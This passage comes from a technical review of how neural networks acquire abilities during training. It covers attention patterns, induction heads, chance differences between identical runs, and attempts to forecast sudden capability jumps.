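The model soon got the easy first answer right but failed on the rest. It found similar partial solutions in other tasks, such as multi-digit addition, where it first learned whether the sum would have an extra leading 1. On the original task, the model meanwhile began repeating itself, and within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its outputs were the same as the next one. The internal vectors at different output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means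 exactly the same direction.

Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that went to the correct positions. It rose from nearly 0 to about 0.8 over training, and much of the rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling. The repetition and the similarity between vectors also began to decline before the loss dropped.

To test whether attention was the cause, the researchers multiplied attention to the correct positions by ten from the start of training. The model learned faster, and its internal vectors never became as similar. Multiplying attention by 0.2 or 0.5 instead prolonged the plateau. The researchers also started training with parts copied from a fully trained model. Copying the attention pattern eliminated the plateau, but copying the feed-forward layer or the token vectors made little difference.

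Most of these experiments used one layer with linear attention, a variant without softmax, although Gopalani and Hu report similar results with softmax. They also found repetition early in the training of real language models. In Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity between internal vectors rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, it was 0.93 at step 150 and fell to 0.43 by step 600. These results show that language models go through the same degenerate phase, but not that attention improves before each new ability. Repetition would not help predict when a specific ability will appear, because it ends so early. The share of attention on the correct positions would be far more informative, but measuring it, like measuring restricted loss, requires knowing the solution in advance.

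### Jumps with softmax, gradual growth without it

Whether attention improves gradually may depend on softmax. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer et al., 2026) develops a Bayesian theory of how a single head learns to copy the previous token, the first half of the induction circuit. The theory finds the attention pattern that best balances fit to the data against a penalty for large weights. It describes any pattern by two order parameters, which measure how much the head attends to all tokens equally and how much it attends to the previous one.

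With softmax, the best pattern stays close to uniform until the training set reaches about 300 sequences. Then it jumps to copying, a first-order transition. Softmax is exponential, which makes a half-formed pattern a bad bargain. Suppose that a text has 25 tokens and the head gives the correct one a higher score than the others:

| Lead in score | Attention on the correct token | Penalty, relative to a lead of 1 |
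|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 2 | 24% | 4 |
| 4 | 69% | 16 |
| 6 | 94% | 36 |

The penalty grows with the square of the lead, while the improvement in fit at first grows roughly with the square of the attention. A lead of 4 has 16 times the penalty of a lead of 1 but improves the fit about 55 times as much. As the amount of data grows, a better fit becomes more valuable but the penalty stays the same, so a strong pattern becomes worthwhile before a moderate one does.

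Linear attention uses the scores directly, without the exponential, and the best pattern can grow from zero. With very few training sequences, the head attends to no tokens. At a continuous transition, it begins to attend to all tokens equally, and this pattern is fully formed by about 100 sequences. As the training set grows past roughly 300, attention shifts gradually towards the previous token. Networks trained in the ordinary way matched the theory closely for both kinds of attention.

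Lavie and colleagues conclude that the onset of copying is intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities in softmax attention, which most language models use, because no signal precedes it. Linear attention gives ample warning, since fluctuations grow before its transition and the copying pattern then develops slowly.

That claim goes further than the theory, which compares finished networks trained on different amounts of data and doesn't describe the checkpoints of a single run. A network with enough data still has to move its weights from the uniform pattern to the copying one, and its attention may pass through every stage in between. The theory also predicts that, for long texts of *L* tokens, the threshold grows roughly as *L* × (ln *L*)², so doubling the length from 25 to 50 tokens should require about three times as many sequences. It is not yet known whether the result carries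 over to a complete induction circuit, which has two layers and learns from natural text.

### Transplanting attention patterns

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for sudden changes in real language models. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. They tested four abilities: copying a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and naming the person who receives something in a sentence about two people. They used one prompt per ability and dated the ability's emergence to the first checkpoint where the model's top prediction was the correct token.

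When in training the abilities appeared varied widely between runs of the same model size. In the copying task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models also succeeded earlier on average. Word completion appeared early even in small models, but many runs at around 124 million parameters still failed to name the recipient. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose suddenly, so the jump was not caused by all-or-nothing scoring.

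After the first 512 steps, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about two billion tokens, so a rise that looks vertical could have taken all 1,000 steps. Different prompts for the same ability also became solvable at different times, so the average score on a benchmark with many prompts would rise more gradually than the score on any one of them.

To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the first successful checkpoint with the one before it. They ran the prompt through the later model and recorded each head's attention pattern. Then they ran the same prompt through the earlier model, but forced one head to use its pattern from the later model. They changed nothing else in the earlier model, including the values that the head passed on. After testing every head, they selected the 16 that raised the probability of the correct token the most and replaced all 16 patterns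 together. This recovered most of the jump. In the copying task, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to be copied, much like the two halves of an induction circuit.

The transplant shows that the earlier model failed on that prompt only because it attended to the wrong tokens. It could already carry the right information and turn it into the right answer. A model can therefore fail a test completely when only one part of the mechanism is missing.

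The transplant experiment doesn't prove that the attention heads themselves had changed. A head's pattern depends on the output of all the layers below it, so a change in an earlier feed-forward layer could have redirected the attention. The transplanted patterns also contain much of the solution. In a copying task, a head that already copies whatever it attends to will produce the right answer once its attention is directed to the right token. The researchers went back only one checkpoint, so their result doesn't show how long the other parts of the model had been ready. They also didn't transplant patterns from large models into small ones, so we can't tell whether a small model that never learns the task lacks only the right attention patterns.

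### When the search gets harder

Baherwani and colleagues studied artificial tasks that have a single correct attention pattern, because natural text does not. In one task, a transformer receives 16 bits and must produce 16 more, each of which is the parity of three particular input bits. The average loss fell in steps. Each step came when the model learned one output bit, as two heads narrowed their attention to the right inputs. Runs with different seeds learned the bits in different orders.

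The difficulty depended on how many inputs mattered. With eight input bits, the model could learn any version of the task. With 16, it struggled when about half of them mattered, and with 32 it almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one input or on all of them. This may be because the number of possible sets of inputs is largest when half of them matter. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 bits out of 32, but only one way to choose all 32.

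A second task varied the length of the text while keeping the correct attention pattern equally simple. It used cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each cell's colour depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. As the rows got longer, a plateau appeared and lengthened, and with 512 cells no model made progress within 10,000 steps. Adding a bonus to the attention scores of the correct cells shortened the plateau to about 100 steps at every length. Whether a model learns the same rule gradually, abruptly or not at all can therefore depend on how many irrelevant tokens surround the relevant ones.

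This appears to contradict Aoyama and colleagues, who found that longer texts made induction heads form after fewer updates. They point out that longer natural texts contain more repetition and provide more tokens per update, which can outweigh the harder search. Baherwani and colleagues kept the number of tokens per update fixed, so their experiment isolates the effect of the harder search.

The artificial tasks also suggest why larger models learn sooner. Adding heads consistently improved the results, perhaps because each head searches for the pattern separately, so with more heads, one is more likely to find it. On the parity task, even 128 heads of the smallest possible size worked. Adding layers did not help there, and models with eight or twelve layers failed where a single-layer model succeeded. On cellular automata with many different rules, however, more layers gave steady gains.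 Parameter count alone is therefore a poor predictor of when an attention pattern will form, because models of the same size can have very different numbers of heads and layers.

### Heads before behaviour

The theory predicts that the component heads will appear and attention will sharpen on the relevant tokens before the model's answers improve. In Hoogland and colleagues' small language model, previous-token heads did form before induction heads, so they are an obvious candidate for an early warning sign. Aoyama and colleagues found that accuracy on repeated sequences always rose shortly after the attention scores did. Part of that delay comes from the scoring. Accuracy counts only the top-ranked token, so the correct token can climb from last place among 50,257 to second without raising it. A finer behavioural test may therefore detect the change about as early as inspecting the model's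 internals would.

It is less certain how much warning this gives. Gopalani and Hu saw attention improve well before the loss fell, but in Reddy's network both heads sharpened at the moment of the jump. Xu found that each head's output was unusually varied at or before the point where the head began to perform induction, but ten checkpoints per model are too few to show whether this happened early enough to be a useful warning.

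Xu also found that a model's induction heads change during training. Only about a third of the heads that appeared in either the early set, soon after formation, or the final set appeared in both. Some early heads changed roles, and new ones replaced them. Searching an early checkpoint only for the induction heads found in the finished model would therefore miss many that were active at the time. Searching all heads for the attention pattern is safer.

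Small models often form the same circuit as large ones, but later or in fewer runs. A small model that fails to form it may therefore just have had an unlucky run or too little training. It is harder to predict from a small model when a large one will form the circuit. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads formed at the same point in training in a 50-million-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one under the same settings, whereas in Baherwani and colleagues' tasks the change came earlier, on average, in larger models. The two teams measured different things. Aoyama and colleagues tracked the best score of any head, which starts to rise as soon as one head learns the pattern. Baherwani and colleagues recorded when the model correctly answered a particular prompt, which can require several heads to work together.

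## Why identical training runs can succeed or fail

In the copying experiment, some small Pythia models learned to repeat a string, while others of the same size, trained the same way from a different seed, never did. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, argue that this kind of chance explains many of the jumps in ability seen as models get larger. In their account, each training run either acquires an ability or doesn't, and increasing the model's size mainly improves the odds that it does. They revised the paper in 2026 under the title *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

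### How rising odds can look like a cliff

Suppose a successful run scores 100% on some test, a failed run scores 0%, and the chances of success at four model sizes are 10%, 40%, 70% and 95%.

| Model size | Average score over many runs | Most common score | Chance that a developer with one run per size first sees success here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Second | 40% | 0% | 36% |
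| Third | 70% | 100% | 38% |
| Largest | 95% | 100% | 15% |

The average score rises gradually with model size, but a developer who trains only one model of each size won't see that. There is a 75% chance that the four scores will show a single sharp jump, with 0% up to some size and 100% from there on. Two developers who follow the same recipe will first see success at the same size only about 31% of the time. In 21% of cases the score falls back to zero at a larger size, which a developer would probably blame on a fault in training. Training more models of each size doesn't remove the jump if the developer reports only the most common score, because that score also goes straight from 0% to 100%.

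Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of curve in a counting task. Across model sizes, the runs with seed 93 showed a sudden jump, while those with seed 205 improved almost in a straight line. Sharing a seed doesn't make runs of different sizes related, because a wider network needs a different set of starting weights. Each curve is a set of independent draws, one per size.

### Forty-digit sums

The main experiment tested whether small transformers could add longer numbers than they had been trained on. Zhao and colleagues trained them on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make this feasible, the models wrote the answer starting from the units digit, and each digit was labelled with its position. The researchers trained models of each size from 200 random seeds, varying the number of attention heads per layer from one to 12 in networks with six layers, and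 the number of layers from one to 12 in networks with eight heads per layer.

With one head, or with one or two layers, no run could add 40-digit numbers. With two heads or three layers, the runs suddenly split into two clusters, a larger one that failed and a smaller one that did very well. As the networks grew further, the share of runs scoring above 20% and the average score of those runs both increased gradually. The most common score jumped only later, when successes began to outnumber failures.

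There are two thresholds as network size increases. At the first, a cluster of successful runs suddenly appears, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the networks reaching the minimum capacity for the task. At the second, the most common score jumps because success has become more likely than failure. This later jump need not involve any special change inside the networks.

A counting task gives clearer evidence of a minimum depth. Models had to count from one number to another, with training sequences of up to 30 numbers and test sequences of 60. One-layer networks were nearly perfect at the lengths they were trained on, but all of them failed on the longer sequences, regardless of width.

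On the same task, larger networks weren't always more likely to succeed. As Zhao and colleagues widened a four-layer network, the share of successful runs fell before it rose again. The average score therefore followed a U shape, even though the successful runs kept getting better. From the average alone, a developer could easily have concluded that wider networks were worse at counting, when they were only less likely to learn to count.

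### Lucky neurons

In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why the odds of success depend on network size, for parity tasks with a limited set of training examples. They trained 50 networks for each combination of width and number of examples, and found that extra width could make up for missing examples. Every neuron starts with random weights, and a few happen to start with weights that let them find the relevant bits from fewer examples. A wider network is more likely to contain such a neuron.

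If each neuron had a 1% chance of being lucky and a network needed only one lucky neuron, networks with 10, 50, 120 and 300 neurons would succeed about 10%, 40%, 70% and 95% of the time, as in the invented example. The larger networks would succeed more often only because they have more chances to include a lucky neuron.

Edelman and colleagues also prove a limit for a noisy form of gradient descent. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the odds of learning anything about the hardest parity are at most about

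2 × *r* × *T* × *m* / *C*

where *r* is the number of parameters, *T* the number of training steps, *m* the number of examples, and *C* the number of possible sets of relevant bits. Doubling any one of the first three doubles the limit. A developer can therefore pay for success with a larger model, longer training or more data, or else rely on luck.

This mechanism does not set a minimum capacity, because even a narrow network may get a lucky neuron. A minimum must have another cause, such as a circuit that needs more layers than the network has. This may be why depth produced such a clear limit in the counting task.

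### Failed runs and unfinished runs

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* proposes instead that larger models succeed more often because they learn the necessary attention patterns earlier on average, so more of them finish before training stops. If that is right, some of the failed runs would have succeeded with more training, and final scores fall into two clusters because training ended while some runs were still on their plateau.

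A network that needs more training time can look like one that is too small, which matters when estimating minimum capacity. In *When the Gradient Sees Rank* (2026), which studies networks that store information in matrices, one of five runs learned a composition task within 20,000 steps and four of five within 40,000. On two larger versions of the task, none of five runs succeeded within 40,000 steps. With 80,000 steps, all three new runs succeeded on one version and two of three on the other. The run that failed had still not succeeded at 120,000 steps.

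Longer training doesn't always help. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) reports that transformers either began to infer the rules of a cellular automaton within 18,000 steps or never did, even in runs of 200,000 steps. At one width, a seed that succeeded in a 40,000-step run failed in a separate 200,000-step run, so the seed alone doesn't determine the outcome. These results come from only three seeds per width.

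Zhao and colleagues trained every addition model for 30,000 steps, so their minimum of two heads or three layers applies to that amount of training. The models had stopped improving on sums of the lengths they were trained on, which makes it less likely that the smaller ones failed because they were learning slowly. But in grokking, performance on unseen problems can improve long after performance on the training problems has levelled off.

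### Clusters under a continuous score

Exact-match scoring can split training runs into two clusters even when their losses form no clusters. Suppose the loss per token in a 40-token answer varies smoothly between runs, with equally many runs in each tenfold range from 0.0001 to 1. By the exact-match formula, about 36% of the runs would score above 90%, 31% would score below 10%, and the remaining third would fall in between. A histogram of the scores would have a peak at each end.

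To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst token of each answer and averaged it over the test. They used the worst token because averaging over all the digits would hide the rare errors that make a sum wrong. Unlike exact match, this measure has no threshold that a run can narrowly miss or clear. In the smooth example, it would produce one heap with a long tail.

The addition runs still formed two clusters. The failed counting runs were more spread out but still formed a visible bump at high loss. The split therefore reflects a difference between the networks. A successful run gives a high probability to every digit it needs, while a failed run is badly wrong about at least one, and few runs are in between.

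But scoring runs by their worst token would put a run in the failed cluster even if it had learned nearly everything about long addition except how to handle the last few positions. The result shows that the complete ability is either present or absent, though a failed run may still have most of its parts.

### Eighty copies of Qwen

Training a language model from scratch 80 times is expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with pretrained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and randomized the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer. They then continued training the whole model on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions, and tested it on MMLU. They trained 80 copies of the smaller model for each mixture, but an appendix lists only 20 per mixture for the larger one.

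When multiple-choice questions made up 5% of the mixture, the copies of the smaller model did poorly. At 10%, their scores split into clusters, although the copies differed only in their random starting weights. The share of relevant data therefore had much the same effect as model size did in the addition task.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that skills compete for capacity in a small model, and that chance partly determines which ones it learns. MMLU requires both subject knowledge and the ability to answer in the right format, and they attribute the sudden jumps to learning the format. More multiple-choice questions in the training data would favor this skill over the others.

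The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. Loss also revealed additional clusters among the weak copies trained on the 5% mixture, whose accuracies were all near chance. The distribution of training loss over 80 seeds, however, had a single smooth peak, so a developer who tracked only training loss would have thought the copies were interchangeable.

However, partial reinitialization left most of each copy intact, including the fully trained lower layers and most of what they had learned. The experiment therefore shows that luck affects whether a model relearns to turn its knowledge into an answer. In full pretraining, the lower layers also start out random, and the model has to acquire knowledge while learning to use it. That could make outcomes more varied, or the much longer training could give slow runs time to catch up. The experiment also can't identify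 a minimum capacity for MMLU, because neither model had to learn the ability from scratch.

### Two rules for the same sentence

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch, with 80 seeds per setting. The models had to turn statements into questions. English speakers turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", moving the main verb's auxiliary to the front. A simpler rule, moving whichever auxiliary comes first, gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All the questions in the training data fitted both rules, but other sentences in the data could favour one of them.

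Most training runs of six-layer models applied the correct rule and scored 100% on sentences where the rules differ, while some applied the simpler rule and scored 0%. A statistical test confirmed that the runs formed more than one cluster. In this case, the failed runs had also learned a consistent rule, and chance determined which of the two rules each run learned.

The three-layer models formed one cluster at around 70%, with only a few reaching 100%, rather than splitting clearly into successes and failures. Zhao and colleagues think these models were too small to learn either rule properly. Small models can therefore show a partial ability where larger ones either succeed or fail, and an unlucky large model can do worse than nearly all the small ones.

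The average score can also rise sharply. When sentences favouring the correct rule reached 10% of the relevant training data, the average jumped from near zero to about 80%. The odds that a run would succeed had changed sharply, though testing more closely spaced mixtures might show a more gradual change.

### Between the two older positions

Wei and colleagues took a jump as a sign that an ability appears only in larger models, while Schaeffer and colleagues attributed many jumps to how the models were scored. The addition results support part of each position. The jump between one model and the next can be real, because the two networks also differ under a continuous score. But the smallest size at which a developer sees success may not be the smallest size that can succeed, because with only one run per size, several smaller models may have failed through bad luck.

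In a plain-language summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, the researchers write that the switch "isn't really sudden at all." That fairly describes how the odds of success changed in most of their experiments, but in the addition task, successful runs first appeared abruptly. Their account also starts from the split between runs, so it still needs a mechanism, such as the sudden formation of an attention pattern, to explain why a network ends up at one extreme or the other.

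### A few small models with the full ability

This theory predicts that a few small models above the minimum capacity will already have the full ability, even if most have none of it. No model below the minimum will have it, however many a developer trains. The best run is therefore more informative than the average, since one success proves that the size is sufficient.

Finding that success can take many runs:

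| Odds of success per run | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 40% | 6 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

If ten training runs in a row fail, each run could still have had up to a 26% chance of success. In the addition task, the 200 failures at each size below the minimum are compatible with a chance of up to 1.5%. Many failures can show that success at a given size is rare, but they can't prove that the model is too small to succeed.

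The search may still be practical. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the data, needs about 1% of the computation, so 29 such runs use less than a third of the computation needed to train the large model. But a model this small may fall below the minimum capacity. All 29 runs would then fail, and the developer would learn little about the large model.

### Repeated runs of larger models

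The addition task may exaggerate the role of luck. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) avoids testing models on inputs longer than those in training because the results are so sensitive to random seeds and the order of the training data. He also argues that learning becomes unpredictable when the data contain too few examples of intermediate difficulty. If so, identical runs should differ much more on abilities that the training text covers poorly than on those it covers well.

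Results on ordinary benchmarks do look stable across seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared the same 50 Pythia runs that the copying experiment used. Accuracy was generally consistent on the four tasks where the models beat chance. Only two runs stood out, and both had sudden loss spikes during training.

Runs can have similar average scores even if luck determines much of what each one learns. If each run had an independent 50% chance of mastering each of 1,000 questions, the runs would master different questions, but their total scores would have a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. On individual answers, agreement between the Pythia runs was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing, so it doesn't prove that each run had a different set of abilities.

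Runs of larger models may also differ less from one another. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token predictions of five of the ten Pythia runs at each size. After about 2,000 steps, the larger models' predictions slowly became more alike, while the smallest models' predictions stayed about as far apart as they had been before training. But on rare tokens, the runs' predictions ended up further apart than they had started. This is consistent with luck mattering most for material that is rare in the training data, though a difference in predictions does not necessarily mean that a run lacks an ability.

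The most relevant evidence from bigger models comes from Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024). *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens, changing only the starting weights. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, the models averaged 4.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If one model had given all the correct answers, the standard deviation would have been about 13 points for the same average. All ten models could solve a few of the problems, which is the graded behaviour expected from the exact-match formula.

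On MMLU, the ten models averaged 25.9%, where guessing gives 25%. Their scores varied about as much as they would from guessing, so none had learned the task early. The same models averaged 37.5% when Madaan and colleagues scored the wording of each answer instead of its letter, so they already had some of the knowledge but hadn't learned to answer by letter. On the standard version, which scores the letter, a single 13-billion-parameter model trained for longer improved sharply at around 800 billion tokens, measured by both accuracy and a continuous score.

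These MMLU results count only weakly against the theory. Ten failures can't rule out a one-in-ten chance of success, and the 7-billion-parameter runs may have stopped long before any could have succeeded. All ten saw the training data in the same order, which removed one source of random variation between them. Following several of the runs past 800 billion tokens would show whether they jump at about the same point or at widely different ones.

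The 2026 evidence from full pretraining, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, supports the forecast, but only for fairly elementary abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters. For a harder ability, the range of model sizes where chance determines whether a run learns it could be much higher, among models that developers usually train only once.

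## How well precursors have forecast jumps

Researchers found most of the precursors described so far by studying training runs in which they already knew when an ability had appeared. Predicting whether and when an ability will appear is much harder. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) sets standards for testing such predictions.

The event needs a definition that doesn't depend on how the run turns out. Howe at first dated an ability to when a run reached half its own highest score, but a single late outlier in one Pythia model distorted the date. A fixed threshold avoids this. The forecaster sees only the record up to the current step and may raise one alarm. The lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the event.

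Lead time means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of runs that set off the alarm but never gain the ability. An alarm that goes off at the start of every run never misses a jump and has the longest possible lead time. To measure false alarms, researchers need blocked runs, in which the ability cannot arise, because an ordinary run that fails might have succeeded with more training. Howe blocked some runs by removing the training data that the ability depends on, and others by leaving out a layer that the circuit needs. The forecaster must also fix every threshold before seeing the test runs.

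### Thirty runs of one small model

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their seeds, on an artificial language in which passages repeated at varying distances. The event to be forecast was the induction transition, which Howe dated to when a model's loss was at least 2 nats lower on the second copy of a random sequence than on the first, in two consecutive tests. A difference of 2 nats makes the correct token about 7.4 times as probable. The alarm went off when a head in the first layer gave at least 10% of its attention to the previous token.

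The transition came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm preceded it in all 30 runs. The rank correlation between alarm and transition times was 0.977. The median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training steps before the transition. Aoyama and colleagues' formula, which is based on batch and context size, would have predicted the same transition step for all 30 runs.

A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, even though Howe chose the threshold with hindsight. The loss therefore identified the jump as it was happening. Small early gains in copying had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the date of the jump.

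Howe used half the runs to predict that the transition would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The transition came within that range in all 15 of the other runs. Without the alarm, a forecaster would have needed a range of 1,750 steps to cover all the runs, so the alarm narrowed the range to about a sixth of that.

There were also 15 blocked runs. Ten used the same language without repetition, so the models had nothing to copy, and five used single-layer networks. None of the 15 set off the alarm. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form anyway in the ten runs without repetition, but in this language the head was useful only for copying.

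### Blind tests and a trap

Howe then applied the rule, unchanged, to new kinds of runs. All ten transitions fell inside the forecast interval when the network was wider and the text less repetitive, and nine out of ten did with a new language that had different token-pair statistics. Each test also included three blocked runs, and the rule produced no false alarms.

Howe next tried to break the rule with a language in which the previous token helps predict the next one even when there is nothing to copy. A previous-token head should therefore form whether or not induction is possible. The head did form, and it set off the alarm in all ten runs in which induction was blocked, in one case as early as step 650.

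A combined signal, which required the previous-token head and a small improvement in copying to appear in the same test, fixed this. It gave no false alarms on the blocked runs in either language. In the new language, it put the ten successful runs in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe had settled on the combination before these runs, although two earlier attempts at a trap language had not worked as intended.

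The trap matters because a previous-token head also helps with common phrases in ordinary text, so in a real model its appearance alone would be poor evidence that induction is coming. In all, 33 blocked runs produced no false alarms when Howe used the right signal for the language, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

The fixed interval also turned out to depend on the training recipe. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and transition 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. But over 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the transition. This gives a proportional rule:

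transition step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

Howe fixed an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, then tested it at a new learning rate, where it covered all five runs. But the interval is wide. After an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480, which is most of the range across the original 30 runs. The proportional rule is more useful for a new recipe than for a familiar one, where it adds little to knowing the step at which the jump usually occurs. Howe has no explanation for the figure of 84%.

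### Alarms for grokking

Forecasts did much worse in Howe's earlier work on grokking, which covered 466 runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digit recognition. For the digits, a combination of several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay between memorising and generalising. The warning disappeared when Howe changed the training method in ways that shifted the timing. The combination had avoided false alarms by relying partly on the overall size of the weights, which the new methods controlled directly.

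On modular arithmetic, no alarm kept its false-alarm rate below 5%. Some blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before their jumps. Another alarm, which required no knowledge of the solution, at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it produced false alarms on new runs. Howe concluded that it had mostly been detecting the change in training method.

Other teams have had similar trouble. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) tracked how the probabilities of correct answers were spread over 100 training examples, and raised an alarm when the spread no longer changed in a simple, regular way. The alarm caught four of five grokking runs, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but it also went off on six of the 12 runs that did not grok. A looser threshold caught all five grokking runs but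 gave false alarms on 11 of the 12 others. On another set of seeds, the original rule raised almost no alarms and caught none of the grokking runs in time.

*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tried 63 combinations of signal, threshold and baseline period on a simple network. Only one, based on the size of the gradient, gave early warning of every successful run with no false alarms. With a shorter baseline period, the same signal went off on all five runs trained on random labels, which leave nothing to generalise. A measure of how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies also went off on all five of those runs. Its apparent lead of up to 10,000 steps came from the choice of baseline period, since the alarm nearly always went off as soon as that period ended. One success in 63 attempts could easily be luck, and the paper calls the result exploratory.

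Studies with too few failed runs, including those of the spectral heat capacity, can't show how often a precursor gives false alarms. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports a signal that rose before the jump in 11 of 12 grokking runs, often very early. But only one of its 13 runs on that task failed to grok, which is far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

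### The same order in public models

Howe examined five Pythia models to see whether the previous-token head also appears first in models trained on ordinary text. After 1.07 billion tokens, the best head gave 37% of its attention to the previous token, while copying was still almost absent. At the next checkpoint, after 2.1 billion tokens, the advantage on repeated sequences had reached 9.7 nats in the model Howe describes.

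In two generations of OLMo models, a previous-token head also appeared before copying. The older model had the head at 8 billion tokens and passed the copying threshold by 12 billion. The newer one had the head at 1 billion tokens and could copy by its next checkpoint, at 21 billion. Aoyama and colleagues had left OLMo out of their study because they expected the transition to happen before its first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens. In the older model, it took at least twice that many tokens.

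This confirms the order but not the forecasts, because all five Pythia models jumped at the same checkpoint. A forecaster could have been right about all five by naming that checkpoint each time.

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) estimated from five Pythia models that induction forms at 1.241 times the step at which the previous-token head forms, then applied that ratio unchanged to six others. All six forecasts were within 25%, with a median error of 5%. Forecasts based on randomly chosen heads had a median error of about 42%, but predicting the same step for every Pythia model is a more important comparison, and it might have done about as well. Five of the six new models were also close relatives of those used to fit the ratio. The better evidence comes from an OLMo model with a different architecture and different training data, where the ratio was 1.244. Howe's ratio of 1.19 is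 similar, although Howe and Dong used different thresholds.

Dong presents these forecasts as a counterexample to Lavie and colleagues' conclusion that the onset of copying in softmax attention is unpredictable. But Lavie and colleagues' theory concerns the previous-token head itself, whose appearance nobody has yet forecast. Howe and Dong both make their forecasts only after that head has appeared.

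Dong's other experiments show that the previous-token head can be a misleading precursor of induction. A Pythia model with 70 million parameters was trained on plain text for 3,600 steps, then on a mixture with many repeated passages. It did not acquire induction in 4,400 further steps, although a fresh model did so in about 500. The previous-token head had kept growing and the loss had fallen smoothly, but the other heads had settled into fixed patterns. Resetting the weights that determine where heads attend made induction learnable again in all six runs. A forecast based on the previous-token head would have been wrong for this model, because no other heads were free to complete the circuit.

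### Counting rare successes

The forecasts so far each follow a single training run. Forecasting across model sizes is a different problem, because a developer wants to know what a large model will do before training it.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, start from the idea that small models do succeed, but too rarely for ordinary tests to detect. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until *r* of them are correct, then estimates the success rate as *r*/*K*, where *K* is the number of samples taken. With a limit of 100,000 samples per question, it can detect success rates of about one in 100,000. The researchers usually stopped after one or two correct answers, which makes the estimate for a single question rough, so they averaged over many questions.

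By the exact-match formula, the success rate should depend on the number of parameters *N* as follows:

success rate = exp(−c × N^−α)

A plot of log(−log(success rate)) against log *N* should therefore be a straight line. Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on code mixed with other text. They fitted the line to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the success rate of the largest model in each series. They did this for each test as a whole and for each question separately. For questions that small models almost never solved, they used the loss on the correct answer as a guide.

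| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from separate questions | Forecast from the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, code-only series | 5.99% | 5.99% | 6.55% |
| Programming, mixed series | 4.28% | 4.40% | 5.19% |
| Reasoning about dates | 0.35% | 0.35% | 0.38% |
| Naming a film from emoji | 0.26% | 0.31% | 0.24% |

The first forecast was off by 0.05% of the true value, the figure the paper highlights, but the emoji forecast was off by 19%. The forecasts are good, but they extrapolate only a short distance. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times as much computation. Its success rates were still 6% or less, so the forecasts covered the slow growth before a jump and not the steep part of the curve.

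PassUntil should work when an ability is a long chain of small steps that all improve smoothly. But if the steps improve at different speeds, a straight-line forecast would be too high. Hu and colleagues prove that growth then slows relative to the formula, because the fast-improving steps soon have little left to contribute and further growth depends on the slow ones.

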